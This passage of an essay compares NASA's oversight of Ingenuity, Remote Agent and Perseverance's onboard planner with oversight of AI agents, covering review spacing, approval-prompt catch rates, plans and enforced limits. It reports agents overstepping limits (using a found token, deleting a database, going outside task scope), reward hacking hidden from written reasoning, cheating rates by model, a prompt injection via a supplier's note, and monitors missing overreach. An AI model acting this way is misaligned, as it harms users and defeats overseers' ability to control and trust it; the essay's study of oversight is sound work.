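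A fixed checkpoint comes at a set step or time, regardless of what has happened so far. Ingenuity's team had one after every flight, because the helicopter could not take off again without new commands. Other checkpoints depend on risk. An agent may stop to ask about an action it is unsure of, or the harness may hold any action that matches a rule, such as a refund above $50. People can also review work afterward by reading a log or a sample of finished jobs while the agent continues.

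Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, recommend fixed checkpoints for steps that always need a review. Where only some cases need one, they prefer to let the agent ask for it, which they call escalation. In one of their examples, a public office's agent classifies incoming documents, summarises them and emails them to the right department. At first, an expert had to confirm each email. As the classifier improved, the designers dropped this step, and the agent now refers a document to an expert only when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. This saves a lot of reading, but a document that the classifier mislabels with high confidence is emailed without review.

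Safin and Balta also describe write staging, in which an agent's changes stay in draft until someone makes them final. The online shop could have its agent prepare refunds overnight as pending payments, for a person to release in the morning. The reviewer would see the whole night's work at once and could still cancel any of it, but customers would wait a few hours longer for their money.

Agents do stop to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined half a million sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. About 12% of its stops were to request missing passwords, tokens or access. Crane's agent had a problem of this kind and used a token it had found instead of asking. Anthropic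 cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments, so the shop cannot assume that all is well just because an agent hasn't asked for help.

### What Ingenuity's team saw, and when

The first data from a flight were brief, but on Flight 1 a few altimeter readings were enough to show JPL that the helicopter had climbed, hovered and landed. To explain a fault, such as the swinging on Flight 6, JPL needed the fuller data and images that came later.

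The engineers also needed evidence that did not depend on the helicopter's own calculations. After a flight, they located it using a picture, which showed where it had landed even if its software had calculated a different place.

The team sent its corrections before the next flight. The dust storm that delayed Flight 19 left debris on the window of the navigation camera. Like the helicopter's shadow, debris moves with the camera, and the software could mistake it for part of the ground. The team sent a mask marking the parts of each picture the software should ignore, and Ingenuity flew again in February 2022.

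Evidence sometimes came late. After Flight 52, in April 2023, a hill blocked the radio link between the helicopter and the rover, and JPL heard nothing for 63 days. After Flight 72, pictures showing the broken blades took six days to arrive. Neither delay made any damage worse, because the helicopter was waiting on the ground. An agent that keeps working while it waits for a review can do more harm in the meantime.

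### How far apart to place reviews

Suppose the shop's refund agent works around the clock and occasionally starts making a mistake that continues until someone notices, such as the wrong Norwegian refunds. Call each such mistake a deviation. Let c be the cost of one review, h the number of deviations that start per hour, g the damage each one does per hour, and T the hours between reviews. If every review catches every deviation, a deviation lasts half an interval on average, so:

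cost per hour = c / T + h × g × T / 2

Longer intervals save money on reviews but let deviations run longer. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at:

cheapest interval = √(2c / (h × g))

If a review costs $50, a deviation starts once in 100 hours (h = 0.01) and each does $400 of damage an hour, the cheapest interval is √(100 / 4), or 5 hours. Other intervals cost more:

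| Hours between reviews | Cost of reviews per hour | Damage per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $2 | $52 |
| 2.5 | $20 | $5 | $25 |
| 5 | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| 10 | $5 | $20 | $25 |
| 24 | $2 | $48 | $50 |

The shop does not need precise figures, since an interval double or half the best length raises the cost by only a quarter. The best review frequency rises with the square root of the error rate, so an agent that goes wrong four times as often needs review only twice as often.

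John Young published a similar formula in 1974 for long computations that might crash. Saving the computer's state takes time, but a crash destroys all the work since the last save, which on average is half the interval between saves. Young's problem was simpler in one respect, because operators notice a crash, whereas a reviewer can check a wrong refund and miss the error.

If each review catches a deviation with probability p, the deviation survives a further 1/p − 1 intervals on average, and the formula becomes:

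cheapest interval = √(c / (h × g × (1/p − 1/2)))

If p is one half, the interval in the example falls to about 2.9 hours and the total cost rises to about $35 an hour. These figures assume that each review has an independent chance of catching the mistake, but a reviewer who does not know the Norwegian tax rules will probably miss it every time.

The model fails for a single irreversible act. Crane's agent deleted the database in nine seconds, and no interval between reviews would have reduced the damage. Only a check before the action can prevent such a loss, and it is worth making if:

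chance the action is harmful × chance the check catches it × damage > cost of the check

Suppose one deletion in 1,000 would destroy $50,000 worth of data, and a reviewer catches half of the harmful deletions. Checking a deletion then saves $25 on average and costs perhaps 50 cents of the reviewer's time. Checking a search of the shop's files would waste money, because a search can do almost no damage. An undo period such as Railway's 48 hours makes reviews between stretches useful again for deletions, if they happen at least every two days.

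### What people do with approval prompts

The catch rate, p, is hard to estimate, and the largest body of data on it comes from Anthropic. Claude Code long asked users by default to approve commands and changes to files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rates alone do not prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

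More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

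Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it judges too risky. Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the commands. The testers rejected only six that auto mode would have allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic had an interest in these results, which it published to support making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not hurt them, and people protecting their own data may take more care. The low stakes would not explain why testers did worse as a session went on, since the stakes stayed the same. But testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones.

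In the spacing model, a lower catch rate shortens the cheapest interval between reviews and raises the total cost. In the example, a 17% catch rate gives an interval of about 1.5 hours and a total cost of $66 an hour, while a 5% rate gives 0.8 hours and $125 an hour. These catch rates come from single prompts, and people may do better when they review a whole stretch. But if frequent reviews wear people out, a team that responds to missed mistakes by adding reviews may catch even fewer.

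Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text commands that can do almost anything on a computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the permission prompt did not make the effects of the command clear. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

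*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than from growing trust. One interviewee had refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals.

Experienced users seem to approve fewer steps and interrupt more often. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was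 to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures show that people were paying attention, but don't measure how many dangerous actions they missed.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Better prompts can help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines actions that look harmless by themselves. In one case, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

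Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
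| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better may have helped further, but with 20 people per display the difference could be chance. Reviewers with the two fullest displays took at least twice as long as those with the short description. Using such a display for every call would at least double the shop's review load, so it makes more sense to keep it for the few actions that need a careful decision.

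Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people supervise an AI assistant better when they decide beforehand what it may do. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked only about 40%. This group had mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action outside the task, they approved it two thirds of the time. Some may have wanted the extra help, since going beyond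 a task is not always harmful.

In both of these experiments, people caught far more of the bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that bad requests were more common in these two. They made up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and seven of the 18 in Yan's, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. Reviewers who rarely see anything wrong have less reason to keep looking. Everyday work with an agent is probably closer to Anthropic's test.

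### Tests as evidence

A reviewer does not have to read everything an agent has produced if tests can check the result. Sumner (2026) describes an extreme case in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He used Claude agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from about 535,000 lines of the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the finished change added more than a million lines. One person reading 500 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours to read it, roughly a working year.

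Bun already had a test suite with about a million assertions, each checking that the program does one thing correctly. The tests were written in a different language from either the old or the new version, so they could run on both. They measured what the program did, regardless of whether an agent considered its work finished.

Sumner had at least two other agents look for faults in the code each agent wrote. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning. In one case they found that some code would free the same memory twice, even though it had passed the compiler, which translates code and rejects many errors.

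Sumner tried three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. Within about two minutes of the full run, agents were interfering with one another's work by running commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands and resumed. When something went wrong, Sumner's policy was to fix the process that produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand.

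Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model. The reviewing agents were also Claude, so they may have shared some of the writing agents' blind spots. Few jobs come with a million existing assertions and an old version to compare against. The shop could test its agent's refunds on last year's orders, but it would have no correct answers for Norway until someone worked them out.

### The agent's own account

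When tests are lacking, a reviewer may turn to the agent's explanation of what it did, or to the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Either can leave out what matters most. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes what happened when training put pressure on a model's written reasoning as well as its results. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main figures. The researchers were looking for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

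During training, signs of such shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about them in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, while the number the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A reviewer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a fall of about a tenth, even though the total had risen.

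The run was small and was not part of any model Google released. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. Written reasoning can therefore be useful evidence, but its value depends on how the developer trained the model. A shop that buys access to an agent usually cannot find that out.

Anthropic shows the model that reviews an agent's actions only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that the agent's explanations cannot persuade it to approve something. When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the reviewing model did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Even without this extra material, it missed 17% of the cases, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes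 changes themselves.

Zhu and Cai recommend comparing the observed state of the world with the goal, instead of asking the model whether it succeeded. For the shop, that means checking refunds in the bank's records. JPL did much the same when it located the helicopter from a picture of the ground.

### Matching the review to the risk

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped write the Singapore Consensus on research priorities in AI safety, which came out of a May 2026 meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes in Singapore. A companion report gives ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including one on human oversight. According to the report, people cannot approve every action in a long chain, so they should make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible the actions are. They may approve an action beforehand, monitor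 the agent as it works, review its actions in batches, or use other AI systems to help them. Developers should build agents that can pause and ask, and the organisations that use them should decide when the agents must do so.

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

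Under the same principle, an agent should earn more autonomy by showing that it is reliable. Ingenuity's team worked this way when it lengthened the flights step by step, with good data on how each one had gone. An agent's clean record, though, depends partly on how well reviewers have looked for faults. Suppose an agent goes wrong in one stretch out of 20. The chance that 50 reviews in a row find nothing is about 8% if reviewers catch every fault, 28% if they catch half, and 71% if they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. Before relaxing its checks, the shop could estimate its reviewers' catch rate by occasionally planting harmless fake faults in the work and counting how many are reported.

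## Approving goals and limits in place of exact steps

Ingenuity's team approved a fixed sequence of waypoints for each flight. With a more autonomous machine, people could instead approve goals (what it should achieve) and limits (what it must never do), and let it choose the steps.

A sequence of steps allows one course of action, apart from whatever the machine does when something fails, so a reviewer who approves it can predict what the machine will do. Goals with limits allow every course that meets the goals and stays within the limits, so the reviewer has to find even the worst of them acceptable. The reviewer often can't predict which course the machine will take, but can still predict what it won't do, as long as something enforces the limits.

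### Remote Agent in 1999

In May 1999 NASA let software plan a spacecraft's activities for the first time. The software, Remote Agent, came from JPL and NASA's Ames Research Center and ran on Deep Space 1, a spacecraft that was testing new technologies. A planner turned goals from Earth, such as running the ion engine or photographing asteroids, into a timed plan, which an executive program carried out. A diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of how the spacecraft should behave and proposed repairs when the two didn't match.

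Remote Agent took over on 17 May for a test meant to last two days. On the second day, engineers noticed that the ion engine was still running after the plan called for it to stop. The executive had stalled because a gap in its code left two of its processes waiting for each other forever if a signal arrived at exactly the wrong moment.

Ground tests had never triggered the fault, which is common with errors of timing. If two processes each take ten steps, the number of orders in which the steps can occur is:

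orders = 20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

Each test run tries only one of the possible orders. In 1997 researchers had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive with a program that searches through the orders systematically.

The engineers stopped the experiment, traced the bug and prepared a shorter test of about six hours. They left the code unchanged because the bug was unlikely to recur in such a short test. On 21 May Remote Agent took over again, handled several simulated faults, including a stuck thruster valve, and met the remaining objectives. The plan itself had no errors, so a person checking it line by line would still have missed the bug.

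### What Perseverance's planner may change

NASA's Mars rovers kept using sequences for more than two decades after that. JPL's engineers proposed an onboard scheduler for the Spirit and Opportunity rovers in 2007 and considered one for Curiosity, but neither mission adopted one (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, 2025).

Perseverance also began with a master sequence, which fixed when the rover would wake, warm its motors, start each activity and go back to sleep. Planners couldn't predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they allowed extra time and energy for everything. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of Curiosity in which activities took an average of 28% less time than allotted. The leftover time wasted energy, because a rover that is awake uses power faster than its generator supplies it, even when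 idle.

On 5 October 2023 the mission switched to software called On Board Planner, which draws up the timetable on Mars. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, describe it as artificial intelligence, but it is a search program and contains no language model. People still send a plan every day or every few days. They and the software divide the decisions roughly like this:

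| People decide | The software decides |
|---|---|
| Which activities the plan contains, and the commands in each | Which of them fit into the day |
| The earliest and latest time for each activity | The exact start |
| The priorities, and which activities depend on others | The order, where those rules leave it open |
| How far the battery may run down, and how full it must be at the end | When the rover wakes and sleeps |
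| Which activities need warm hardware | When heating starts and how long it lasts |

The software takes the activities in order of priority, puts each one in a slot that satisfies all the limits, and never moves it afterward. This can produce a worse timetable than a full search would, but it takes little computing, and the rover's processor runs at only 133 megahertz.

During the day, the software starts an activity early if the previous one finishes early, and delays it if the hardware is still too cold. It ends activities that overrun their cutoff. If an activity fails or waits too long, the software makes a new timetable and may drop an activity that no longer fits. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports an average of 16 revisions a day.

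Throughout, the rover has to communicate at its scheduled times, stay below a peak power limit and avoid using the same hardware for two activities at once. The mission's planners also keep its battery at or above 40% charge.

The dependencies between activities need careful wording. In one of Parjan and Gaines's tests, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. Engineers made A fail, and the software removed C. Activities D and E still ran, because their rules required only that the preceding activity had finished or had never been on the timetable. If D had required C to finish, the software would have removed D too. A strict rule keeps an activity from running in the wrong circumstances, but it can also let one failure cancel much of the day's plan. The team that plans the rover's drives requires success for some dependencies and uses the looser rule for others.

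The software cannot invent an activity or rewrite one. According to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025), the team told the mission's scientists, who were worried about losing control, that the planner adjusts the times and "YOU control the content". Hazelrig and colleagues add that a plan never contains alternative days, so the team will not return after a day set aside for driving and find that the rover drilled a rock instead.

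### What a reviewer can predict about the day

Five activities with no rules about order can run in 120 different orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). If one is a drive and another photographs the place where it ends, the photographs must come after the drive, which leaves 60 orders. Fixing the order of any three activities instead leaves 20, and fixing the order of all five leaves one, which is an exact sequence. If the plan also has three optional activities, up to eight combinations of them are possible, and start times vary as well.

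JPL's engineers at first expected to deal with this by simulating many possible days before approving a plan, which Hazelrig and colleagues call simulating "the multiverse". The team gave that up and now simulates the most likely day on a detailed copy of the flight software, approves the plan, and reacts to real problems when they occur.

They argue that this is generally enough because the rover's work rules out most combinations. Most of the cameras need daylight, for instance, and the instruments on the mast cannot operate while the arm is placing an instrument on a rock. The flight software also has its own fault responses. If the planner drops an activity, this usually just delays the scientists, since they can put it in a later plan. A team that could lose the rover by dropping an activity would presumably want to simulate more days.

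Operators still had to learn how the rover would behave. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, experienced staff sometimes assumed it would make clever choices, such as waiting to save heat, and were surprised at how "dumb" it was. About nine times out of ten, it starts an activity as early as people have allowed, even when that wastes energy. JPL taught operators to expect this and built tools on the ground to choose time windows that use less energy.

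The software could also unexpectedly drop an activity with a narrow window if the hardware was colder than expected, because heating took so long that the activity no longer fitted. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) explains that, to prevent this, the ground software adds a helper activity when a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of slack. The helper starts 20 minutes earlier, so that the rover is already awake and warm. This uses extra energy to make the day easier to predict.

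### How JPL came to trust it, and what it gained

JPL introduced the planner slowly. Engineers checked 154 requirements and resolved 57 anomalies, many of the most serious in heating control. They had an unusually good supply of test cases because Perseverance had already spent hundreds of days on Mars following master sequences, and they could convert those plans and rerun them in simulation.

In mid-2023 engineers let the planner control the real rover for about 30 minutes, with dummy activities that moved nothing. Later trials added communication and sleep, and the last covered a whole day of real work. More than 150 staff took a training course before the switch in October. The first version could stretch or compress the timetable but had to keep the activities in order. JPL added reordering and optional activities in 2024, but never switched on several other functions because they were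 not worth the testing they would have needed.

According to Chien, the planner had run 384 plans over 656 sols by 25 September 2025, and the rover had carried out 11,864 activities and driven 17.4 kilometres under the planner's control. No anomaly had forced the team back to master sequences, although the team did use them when the Sun blocked the radio link and during software updates. Waldram counted 25 anomaly reports connected with the new way of working, out of 159 for the whole mission since the switch. Six involved a failed activity. Far more of the problems came to light on the ground than on Mars.

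Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. In a narrower, informal analysis by Chien covering more than 300 sols, 96% of the optional activities ran, adding about 7.7% to those people had directly requested. Chien thinks the planner helps science more by saving energy than by adding activities, because the rover needs fewer days off to recharge and finishes long campaigns sooner.

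These gains are plausible, but the rover cannot repeat the same day with fixed times, so any figure for overall productivity depends on an estimate of what it would have done. Much of the evidence also comes from the people who built the planner.

Some of the benefits were accidental. One optional activity, filming dust devils, ran two hours earlier than planned, which turned out to be a better time to see them. Waldram quotes the scientist, who was delighted. The people who approved the plan had done so without needing to predict this result.

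### Drives that people did not plan in detail

A drive plan can also set a goal with limits. Waldram explains that the team often wants the rover to go as far as it can, so they let it start early and continue until a set time of day or the battery runs too low. One drive in 2023 went 70 metres further than predicted and saved the team a day.

The rover can do this because it picks its own way around rocks, though people still choose where it should go. Its cameras take pictures as it moves, and a separate computer processes them, so the rover does not have to stop to work out its path. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) reports that Perseverance had made about 90% of its journey autonomously by its 1,312th sol, compared with about 6.2% for Curiosity.

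In December 2025 JPL tried handing over part of that job too. Human planners normally study the terrain and set the waypoints for a drive, but Anthropic's model Claude set them for the Perseverance rover's drives on 8 and 10 December. JPL's Rover Operations Center led the test in collaboration with Anthropic, according to JPL's account, *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres in two and a half hours on the second.

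Claude worked from orbital images and elevation maps. The space news site Payload reports that Claude built the route from 10-metre segments, revised it several times, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, the format that human planners use. JPL then ran the commands through a digital twin, a software copy of the rover. R&D World reports that the simulation checked more than 500,000 variables before JPL sent anything to Mars.

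The engineers made minor changes. Pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples beside a narrow part of the route more clearly than the view from orbit, so the engineers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says the rest of the route held up well.

How much a plan leaves open matters more to a reviewer than who wrote it. People drafted the route that Ingenuity flew on Flight 6, while Claude, an AI model, drafted the rover's route and people approved it before the drive. The reviewers were still approving a list of waypoints, which they could inspect and simulate from beginning to end. That made Claude's route easier to check than a day under On Board Planner, even though a person had written that day's activities.

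JPL's reviewers were also in a strong position because they had evidence that Claude lacked, a simulator that did not depend on Claude's judgement, and long experience of the same task. Anthropic, which sells the model, reports the engineers' estimate that Claude will halve route-planning time. Two drives are too few to show that Claude's routes are reliable. If one route in three contained a serious mistake, two good routes in a row would still happen 44% of the time (2/3 × 2/3).

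### Plans from coding agents

Several coding agents can also draft a plan for approval. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and asks questions but does not edit anything until the user accepts its plan. For the postage fault, the agent might write in its plan that the shop's code adds a packing charge once per item instead of once per order, and propose to correct one file and write a new test. A programmer who knows that the charge per item is deliberate can say so before the agent starts on the wrong change.

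Anthropic's users rejected plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that people engage with the plans they review. But a user may reject a safe plan to have it adjusted, so the rejection rate doesn't show how many bad plans people catch.

There is little direct evidence on how well people judge an AI agent's plan. In a 2025 experiment called *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people work with a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out, and people could take part at either stage. This worked well when the plan was good and people stayed involved during execution, but people were too ready to trust plans that merely sounded plausible. Programmers may judge code better than the public judges an assistant's plan, or the plans they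 review may be harder to judge. Programmers also usually lack anything like JPL's digital twin.

There seems to be even less evidence on whether agents keep to the plans people have approved, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. An approved plan is often just more text for the model to read, like the instruction that Yue's agent lost. Chen and colleagues also list "planning drift" among the things that make agents unreliable.

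Sometimes the agent is also right to depart from the plan. If it opens the file and finds that the packing charge comes from somewhere else, it should not edit the file as planned. The programmer could ask it to stop at every departure, but on a long task they would soon be approving single steps, which is tiring. If the agent may depart whenever it sees a reason, the approval covers very little.

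One option is to turn parts of the plan into enforced limits. If the plan names three files, the harness can let the agent edit those freely and pause it when it tries to change a fourth. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose something similar for whole applications. They point out that common specifications for cloud software describe the state a system should reach, whereas a specification for agents has to describe the behaviour they may use to get there. Their specification would also limit how far the application may rearrange itself while running, for example by adding agents. This limit would matter if a plan that the programmer approved for one agent could otherwise end up using ten.

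The goal itself is harder to enforce. An agent told to make the tests pass could rewrite the tests. The harness can prevent that by making them read-only, but it cannot check whether they specify the right postage. JPL has less of this problem with On Board Planner, because people wrote every activity and the software only chooses among them. A coding agent writes the activities as well as scheduling them, so the shop's limits would have to cover many more possible failures.

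### Later Mars helicopters

Designers of later Mars helicopters want to specify less of the flight in advance. In *Hybrid Autonomy Framework for a Future Mars Science Helicopter*, Di Pierno, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) describe software for a larger aircraft that NASA is studying, which would fly long scientific missions and adapt to conditions without human help. The software combines a state machine, which keeps the helicopter in one mode at a time much as Ingenuity's software did, with behaviour trees that choose what to do within that structure. A behaviour tree is a branching set of checks and actions that the software runs through repeatedly. It might first check the battery and head for a landing site if the charge is low, then check whether the ground ahead is safe, and continue along the route only if both checks pass.

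The design is deterministic, so the same readings always lead to the same choice. Engineers can replay a flight to find out why the helicopter turned back. Unlike with Ingenuity, they cannot write out the flight beforehand, because they do not know what readings the helicopter will get. Di Pierno and colleagues tested the framework in Monte Carlo simulations and in the field on Earth.

Other researchers are working on autonomy between flights. A 2025 paper by Connor Basich and colleagues, listed on BibBase, is about software that would let a Mars helicopter assess its health and work out where it is, as a step towards several flights in a row. Ingenuity's team did both jobs on Earth after every landing. If one approval covered several flights, the helicopter would have to decide for itself whether it was fit to take off again. After Flight 71, it would have had to judge whether the falling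 number of tracked features was reason enough to stay on the ground.

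## Whether the pattern carries over to AI agents, premise by premise

JPL's supervision of Ingenuity had three parts. People approved each flight in advance, the software had a fallback response for serious faults, and people reviewed the result after each landing before they approved another flight. A helicopter that cleared itself for its next flight would skip that review. The case for supervising AI agents as JPL supervised Ingenuity is that these three parts are adequate oversight, even if nobody steps in while the machine is working. Oversight is adequate here if losses stay within what people have agreed to risk and people can correct the mistakes of one stretch of work before the next begins.

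The argument is an inference from how JPL worked, and it needs six premises:

1. People can know beforehand the conditions in which the machine will act.
2. Reviewers can tell from the plan what will happen.
3. The machine follows the plan, and nobody is trying to redirect it.
4. The worst loss has a limit, and people have accepted it.
5. There is time and staff to review each stretch.
6. Stepping in during the stretch is impossible or not worth its cost.

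The premise about stepping in is that interruption would add nothing worth having, while the others support the claim that oversight can work without it. A company could satisfy all the others and still be careless if it had an easy way to stop its agent but never connected it.

A strong premise can make up for a weak one. Before Flight 72, the team could not predict how the navigation software would perform over bare sand, but it was mainly risking a helicopter that NASA had been prepared to lose from the start.

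Two jobs at the online shop show how much depends on the task. In the narrow job, a coding agent looks for the postage fault in a separate copy of the shop's code, without an internet connection, and a programmer reads the change before any customer uses it. In the open-ended job, the shop asks an agent to find a cheaper packaging supplier and arrange the first order. Over three days, the agent reads websites, writes to strangers, compares quotes and pays a deposit.

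### Knowing the conditions

People knew the conditions well for Ingenuity's first flights. This premise became weaker as the helicopter flew to places people had seen only from orbit and as the seasons changed the air.

Conditions are easier to control for the coding task than for a flight on Mars. The programmer can keep the files, tools and model version the same and run the job twice. But the copy may not resemble the live shop closely enough.

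The packaging agent will deal with websites that change and people whose answers are hard to predict. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a follow-up to the vending machine experiment in which success in one office did little to predict performance in another. With better models, better tools and a second agent acting as "CEO", the business ran much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system then lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

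Even the list of possible actions may be incomplete when someone approves the job, because many agents find and combine tools as they go. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools act on something instead of only reading it.

One could object that an employer doesn't know what situations a new employee will meet either. The employer mainly needs to know what the person will have access to, and the shop can know that about its agent. This is a good objection where software can refuse an action, because nobody has to foresee the facts if software decides on each tool call as the agent makes it, as Surapani and colleagues propose. But software can check only the conditions that someone thought to write down, and the shop's wrong Norwegian refunds would have passed every check.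 People can therefore know in advance what an open-ended agent will have access to, but not the situations in which it will use that access.

### Telling from the plan what will happen

Engineers could predict a whole Ingenuity flight from its waypoints. Perseverance is already less predictable under On Board Planner, because people know which activities it will do but not exactly when.

If a coding agent's plan names the file, the bug and a new test, the programmer can predict the change but not the steps the agent will take to make it. A wrong prediction does little harm, because the programmer sees the finished change and can throw it away.

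A reviewer who reads the plan "Contact five suppliers and choose the best offer" can tell almost nothing about what the packaging agent will promise in its third email, because that depends on replies nobody has written yet. The plan may also pass through several parties. Surapani and colleagues trace authority from the user to the business that set up the agent, then to the main agent, to any sub-agents it starts, and finally to the tools. Sub-agents can have their own instructions, memories and passwords, so they may follow plans other than the one the reviewer approved.

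Enforced limits make prediction unnecessary when the reviewer can accept everything they allow. The reviewer can do that for the copy of the code, but not for the packaging job, because limits wide enough for that job also allow things the shop would refuse if asked. For example, an agent allowed to send email could accept a three-year contract by email.

Safin and Balta argue that the less chance people have to correct an agent, the less it should be able to do. They also separate changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, from commitments such as payments and final submissions. If the agent can draft the acceptance but not send it, the shop doesn't need to predict what the draft will say. But a person has to read the draft, so the shop no longer approves the whole job in advance.

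### Agents that break the rules

The premise held about as well for Ingenuity as it could for any machine. Its software could fail, but it could not choose a shortcut, and nothing on Mars was trying to mislead it.

Researchers now measure how often AI agents go outside the scope of their task or do something the rules explicitly prohibit. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, counts both as cheating. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. The institute used an AI monitor to find cases and warns that the monitor may miss some, so the results are lower bounds.

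The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own rates at the start of December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. The rates below include three (for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash) from a Ukrainian news site, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

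| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but even the low rates add up. If each stretch were an independent run, the chance of at least one cheat in 50 stretches would be 33% at a rate of 0.8% and 88% at 4.1%. The real figures could be lower, because everyday work may offer fewer chances to cheat than scenarios written to measure cheating.

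### Agents in groups

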